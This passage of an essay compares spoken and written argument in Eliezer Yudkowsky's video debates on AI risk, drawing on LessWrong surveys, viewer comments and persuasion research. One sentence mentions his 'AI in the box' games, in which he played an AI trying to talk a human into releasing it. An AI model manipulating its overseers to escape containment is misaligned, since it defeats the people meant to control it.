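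The 2011 and 2012 surveys asked which catastrophe people thought most likely. In 2011, 180 respondents (16.5%) chose unfriendly AI and 194 chose an engineered pandemic. In 2012, 160 chose AI and 272 chose the pandemic. These numbers understate how many people were worried about AI. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing nearly everyone would be very worried, but would still choose the pandemic if they gave that an 11% chance.

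In the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, a reader analyzed the answers of 822 people. Those with closer ties to LessWrong were more likely to choose AI, with ties measured by karma, time in the community, and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's main series of essays. The essays may have convinced them, or people who already worried about AI may have read more of the essays and stayed longer.

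Far fewer people gave money. In 2012, 961 respondents reported their yearly donations to the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organization that had taken over the Institute's work on teaching people to reason better. At least three quarters gave nothing, but a few gave so much that the average was $309, for a total of about $297,000. The answers vary so widely that at least one person must have reported giving about $50,000. A recording that persuaded that one donor would have brought in as much as one that persuaded 160 average respondents, so even a reliable view count would be a poor guide to donations.

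The Singularity Institute thought its outreach had worked. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it told supporters that it had spent 12 years mostly on building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs. It had needed a community of support and a pool of potential researchers, and it now declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough". Singularity University, a separate organization, had acquired the Summit. The institute was judging its own work and credited all the programs together, so this is weak evidence that the videos produced any researchers. Muehlhauser had come to the institute through LessWrong.

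In June 2010, a writer on The GiveWell Blog, which belongs to a group that evaluates charities for donors, reported that several people had asked for GiveWell's view of the institute. The writer knew about the issue only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from speaking with Michael Vassar, then the institute's president. Seven of Yudkowsky's Bloggingheads dialogues were online by then, but the writer had apparently not relied on any of them.

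## How spoken argument differed from written argument

Before Yudkowsky appeared on Bloggingheads.tv, its founders, Wright and Kaus, told The New York Sun how talking on camera differed from blogging. Wright found it harder to be snide to someone in conversation than in print. Kaus thought viewers might like the speakers more, as "nice guys", but think less of their "intellectual worth", because nobody can seem as dignified on a webcam as in print.

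Wright's claim fits the Lanier dialogue fairly well. In the comments, people called Lanier an idiot and a fool, and one wanted his university to fire him. Yudkowsky, talking to him directly, asked questions and let him finish, and several viewers marveled at his patience. The comparison is imperfect because the commenters were different people and had less to lose by being rude. Some viewers also thought Lanier was being snide, and took his laughter as a way of calling his opponents hilariously naive. Kaus himself remembered a very unfriendly debate between two political journalists, David Corn and Byron York.

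Kaus's claim fits less well. One viewer did notice that a few regulars on the site laughed constantly, which made them seem very likable, and were not very rigorous. But most people who commented on Lanier liked him less after 84 minutes, despite his good humor.

Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, tested something close to both claims. They paired people who disagreed about subjects such as drug legalization and reparations for slavery, and randomly assigned each pair to talk or type. In the pooled results of their first three studies, people who talked felt more understanding than those who typed, by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). They also reported less conflict, as Wright would have expected, although two of the experiments found no reliable difference. Contrary to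 Kaus's fear, they rated their partners as more competent as well as more likable. Pairs on video chat reported slightly less understanding than pairs who only heard each other.

The people who typed were exchanging messages with a partner, though, while Kaus was comparing a talker with a published writer. Yudkowsky had time to revise his essays before publishing them. Someone who does their best work in writing has more to lose by talking than someone who would otherwise have typed a quick reply.

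Kaus also valued having to convince another person in real time, which he thought kept bloggers from hearing only their friends. Bevis and colleagues found that people moved a little further toward their partner's position after talking than after typing. After the Lanier dialogue, a commenter asked why neither the two men nor the viewers had changed their positions.

### Definitions and time to think

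In a blog post, Yudkowsky could link a term to an essay that explained it, and readers who already knew the term could skip the link. On camera, he had to explain the term to everyone or hope they knew it. One regular reader thought of particular blog posts as answers to almost everything Horgan and Lanier said, but a newcomer from Bloggingheads didn't have those answers. Yudkowsky could fix this by starting with definitions, as he did with Pigliucci and at Jane Street, but that left less time for the argument.

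Two speakers can also use a word in different senses for an hour without defining it. When Lanier implied that Yudkowsky was not a humanist, Yudkowsky protested that he was. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky shared the values of traditional humanism but had dropped its metaphysics, which Lanier considered indispensable. The commenter thought they were really arguing over who had the right to the name "humanist". Either man could have made this clear by defining the word.

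Yudkowsky had similar trouble in March 2009 with the astrophysicist Adam Frank, whose book *The Constant Fire* was about science and religious experience. They discussed whether such experience is compatible with science, or worth trying to salvage. Frank kept returning to "the question of Being". One viewer complained that this was a noun phrase that nobody could answer, any more than they could answer "the question of Bunny Rabbits". Another said he would have exploded early on and demanded to know what Frank meant, and that Frank's name-dropping of thinkers would have driven him crazy.

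About 28 minutes in, Frank said that an ideal of pure reason is a poor substitute for what religion gives people. One otherwise unimpressed viewer considered this the most important point of the conversation and did not hear a good answer from Yudkowsky. In the comments, the viewer developed the objection with the example of an uncle who believed that quantum physics lets relatives read each other's minds. The uncle had had setbacks and lost standing in his community. The viewer argued that this false picture of physics made the uncle feel good and that an accurate one would do little for him.

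Someone replied that a false belief might indeed make a person better off, but that nobody can know this without first working out what is true. This is a good answer to anyone choosing what to believe, though it doesn't show that the uncle would be happier if he stopped believing in telepathy. The first viewer accepted the reply but thought it too subtle for most people. The commenters could take as long as they liked to think of the uncle example and the reply to it, while Yudkowsky had a few seconds before the conversation moved on.

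Speakers also have to rely on memory. When Yudkowsky recorded his video answers for LessWrong, one question was which books he had recently found most valuable. He struggled to recall a title, could list few, and said he would probably have answered better in text.

### Interrupting

When Yudkowsky posted his dialogue with Lanier, he wrote that he "was a little too reluctant to interrupt." In writing, he could have quoted Lanier's weakest sentence and answered it without interrupting him. In conversation, someone who hears four doubtful claims in two minutes can interrupt at the first and seem rude, or wait and probably leave at least some of them unanswered.

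One viewer kept expecting Yudkowsky to say something witty that would make Lanier's whole case collapse, and concluded that Yudkowsky was too polite or that the format didn't suit him. Another thought that trying to be polite kept Yudkowsky from pinning Lanier down. The restraint that Wright valued can therefore leave a bad argument unchallenged. A listener made a similar complaint about the Pigliucci dialogue, in which Yudkowsky let intelligence and consciousness be conflated.

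Good interviewers interrupt at the right moment with the right question. One of Yudkowsky's readers praised Will Wilkinson, another Bloggingheads host, for drawing out a fair account of a guest's view and then criticizing it at its weakest point. Yudkowsky instead brought prepared questions he called "probes", such as whether Lanier could name a false belief that he himself held. A prepared question is useful for opening a subject, but the interviewer still has to notice when the guest has not answered it and ask again in a different way.

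### Laughter and stillness

Unlike readers of an essay, viewers of a dialogue could see the speakers' faces, and they treated what they saw as evidence about the argument. They interpreted Lanier's laughter as frustration, as a cover for something uncomfortable and as a technique of persuasion. One viewer felt that Lanier's charm, dreadlocks and laughter appealed to his biases. He tried to resist their influence, but still concluded from Lanier's manner that such a man would be extremely dangerous near a project likely to build human-level AI.

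Yudkowsky became very still while the other person spoke. A viewer commenting under the Frank dialogue joked that he was a robot, that he was saving blood for his brain, or that the video had frozen. Another was glad he had stuck to text in his "AI in the box" games, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human into letting it out. The viewer wrote that anyone would have given in after five minutes of that motionless stare. A third advised him to zoom the camera out and not to button his top button without a tie, apologizing for being superficial but thinking such things might affect people's impression of him.

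One viewer could take the same stillness for patience and another for confusion, so it was poor evidence of what he was thinking. Wright had a similar manner. His viewers told him he was robotic, and he agreed that his "default condition is to look like a robot".

### What experiments say about checking an argument

Readers can stop at a doubtful step, reread it and look something up, but people in a live conversation can't. When Lanier denied having said something, a viewer could settle the matter by replaying the video, but Yudkowsky had to rely on his memory. At Jane Street, nobody corrected his slip about how fast an AI would get through the time since Socrates.

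A commenter with only a dial-up connection said he probably wouldn't have watched the Lanier dialogue even on a faster one. He called video and audio a distraction in intellectual matters, because "your biases will have a field day" with the extra information. He remembered research from the 1990s in which "juries" were most accurate with a written transcript, less accurate with audio and least accurate with video, but he could not find the reference.

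Experiments on detecting lies give his memory little support. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people judge true and false personal stories as transcripts, audio or video. With truths and lies weighted equally, accuracy was about 49% for transcripts, 50% for audio and 47% for video. These differences were not statistically significant, and accuracy was no better than chance in any format. Earlier studies had mixed results. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* describes a large review which found that people did worst with silent video and best when they could hear the speaker. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that fabricated political speeches were easier to judge on video than in a transcript. Viewers of the AI dialogues also had a different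 task from detecting lies, because an honest speaker can give a bad argument.

In a persuasion experiment described in Chaiken's *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (1975), students read, heard or watched a seven-minute argument against paying union workers for a lost Christmas bonus. Half got an easy version, while the others got the same content in longer sentences and rarer words. The psychologist Alice Eagly supervised the work, and she and Chaiken published an experiment with this design in 1976. The table shows how far each group moved toward the speaker's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who received no message.

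| How students received the message | Easy wording | Difficult wording |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Written | 2.94 | 4.73 |

Video worked best for the easy message and writing for the difficult one. This reversal was statistically reliable, although most differences between individual groups were too small to be reliable on their own. Readers also recalled more of the speaker's three arguments, averaging 2.37, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for video viewers.

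Chaiken's difficult message persuaded people better in writing, but she made it difficult only by changing the wording. People often use simpler words when they talk, so the case for AI risk need not be less persuasive aloud, even though it has several unfamiliar steps. Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill, for instance, is easy to follow when spoken. Speech is riskier for the parts that stay difficult in any words, such as why the outcome depends on whether k is above 1.

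Listeners may not realize how much they have missed. In *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, Kasper and Morris report a small experiment in which 24 business-school faculty and graduate students understood messages better by reading than by listening, but did not find either harder. Viewers' statements that a dialogue was clear may therefore be poor evidence that they understood it.

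Chaiken also had an actor deliver the spoken versions either confidently or hesitantly. Students noticed the difference, but it did not significantly change how much he persuaded them. If the same was true of Yudkowsky, the certainty that annoyed some of Aaronson's readers may have affected what they wrote in the comments more than how much he persuaded them.

How much people like a speaker seems to matter more in audio and video than in print. In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly presented a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker in print, audio or video. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) reports that their likable speaker was more persuasive in audio and video than in print, and their unlikable one was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly thought that hearing or seeing the speakers made people pay more attention to them as people, but did not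 measure this directly. Skalski and Tamborini reused the procedure with a speaker who was a university administrator and had recently changed jobs. To make him likable or unlikable, they had him praise or criticize his new university before giving the same speech.

*Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* describes a related experiment with a phone advertisement. The speaker's likability mattered more in audio, while expertise mattered more in writing. This partly supports Kaus. People seem to give an expert's knowledge less weight when they hear the expert, though they may not think the expert knows any less.

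In *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a textbook chapter, Stiff and Mongeau (2016) conclude that no medium, whether live speech, video, audio or print, has an overall advantage. They also cite a study of news in which people with advanced degrees remembered more from text, while people with no more than a high school education remembered more from television. LessWrong readers who disliked video may therefore have been poor judges of what would work for a wider audience.

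Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) found in a much larger and more recent project, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, that people considered political videos much more believable than text but were only slightly more persuaded by them. A video of Yudkowsky could likewise convince viewers that he had said something without making them more confident that it was true.

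In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would read or watch. Outside the laboratory, an essay can't persuade people who won't read it, and Muehlhauser recommended his podcast with Yudkowsky for those people.

### Transcripts

A transcript lets readers skim, search, quote and reread a spoken argument. In 2011, LessWrong users discussed whether Muehlhauser should answer their questions on video or in text. He chose video, but the discussion prompted one user to transcribe Yudkowsky's thirty video answers from January 2010. The transcript was about 16,000 words long, which takes a little over an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

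The volunteer who transcribed the answers set up keyboard shortcuts to pause and skip back, and left out repeated questions, false starts and every "um" and "you know". The volunteer marked unclear names and words with a question mark, and commenters soon confirmed two of the names. One reader who hated watching video said he would never have known what was in the answers without the transcript. He immediately asked for a transcript of Muehlhauser's answers too.

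Cutting the false starts also gives speakers back some of the dignity that Kaus thought they lost on camera. But a transcript loses the speaker's tone. In another of their experiments, Bevis and colleagues had 971 observers listen to or read conversations between people who disagreed. When the conversation had been spoken, observers who read it thought the pair had understood each other less and were in more conflict than listeners did. A transcript of the Lanier dialogue would spare readers the irritating laughter, but might also make the two men seem more hostile than they were. A transcript also can't supply what the speakers left out, such as Pigliucci's answer to a stricter question.

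Someone posted a *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, but MIRI's volunteer transcripts of the Pigliucci and Aaronson dialogues appeared only in 2013, after most of the arguments about those dialogues were over. Recordings can also become hard to find. A later reader of the Frank announcement thought its link now led to a second conversation between the two men, from May 2009, and did not know whether a recording of the first still existed.

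### A recent four-hour conversation

Yudkowsky still argues with critics on camera. In Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, he talks with a computer scientist who wants to keep power decentralized and preserve human institutions as AI develops. Their conversation lasts four hours, nearly three times as long as the 84-minute Lanier dialogue. Christine Peterson moderated it, and the organizers' explicit purpose was to find the two men's cruxes, the points on which their disagreement depends.

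A moderator can stop one speaker and ask the other for a reply, so neither has to choose between being rude and letting a claim pass. Looking for cruxes also encourages speakers to ask which step of an argument the other doubts most, a question Yudkowsky never asked Lanier. Yudkowsky and Miller had an easier start. Foresight Institute describes them as having similar premises and opposite conclusions, whereas Yudkowsky and Lanier could hardly agree on what they were discussing.

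But the extra time makes the argument harder to check. At 150 words a minute, four hours of talk comes to 36,000 words, more than twice the length of the transcript the LessWrong volunteer typed by hand. Software can now produce a rough transcript in minutes, but a reader still has to find the key step in the argument among discussions of secure operating systems, protein folding and nuclear arms control.
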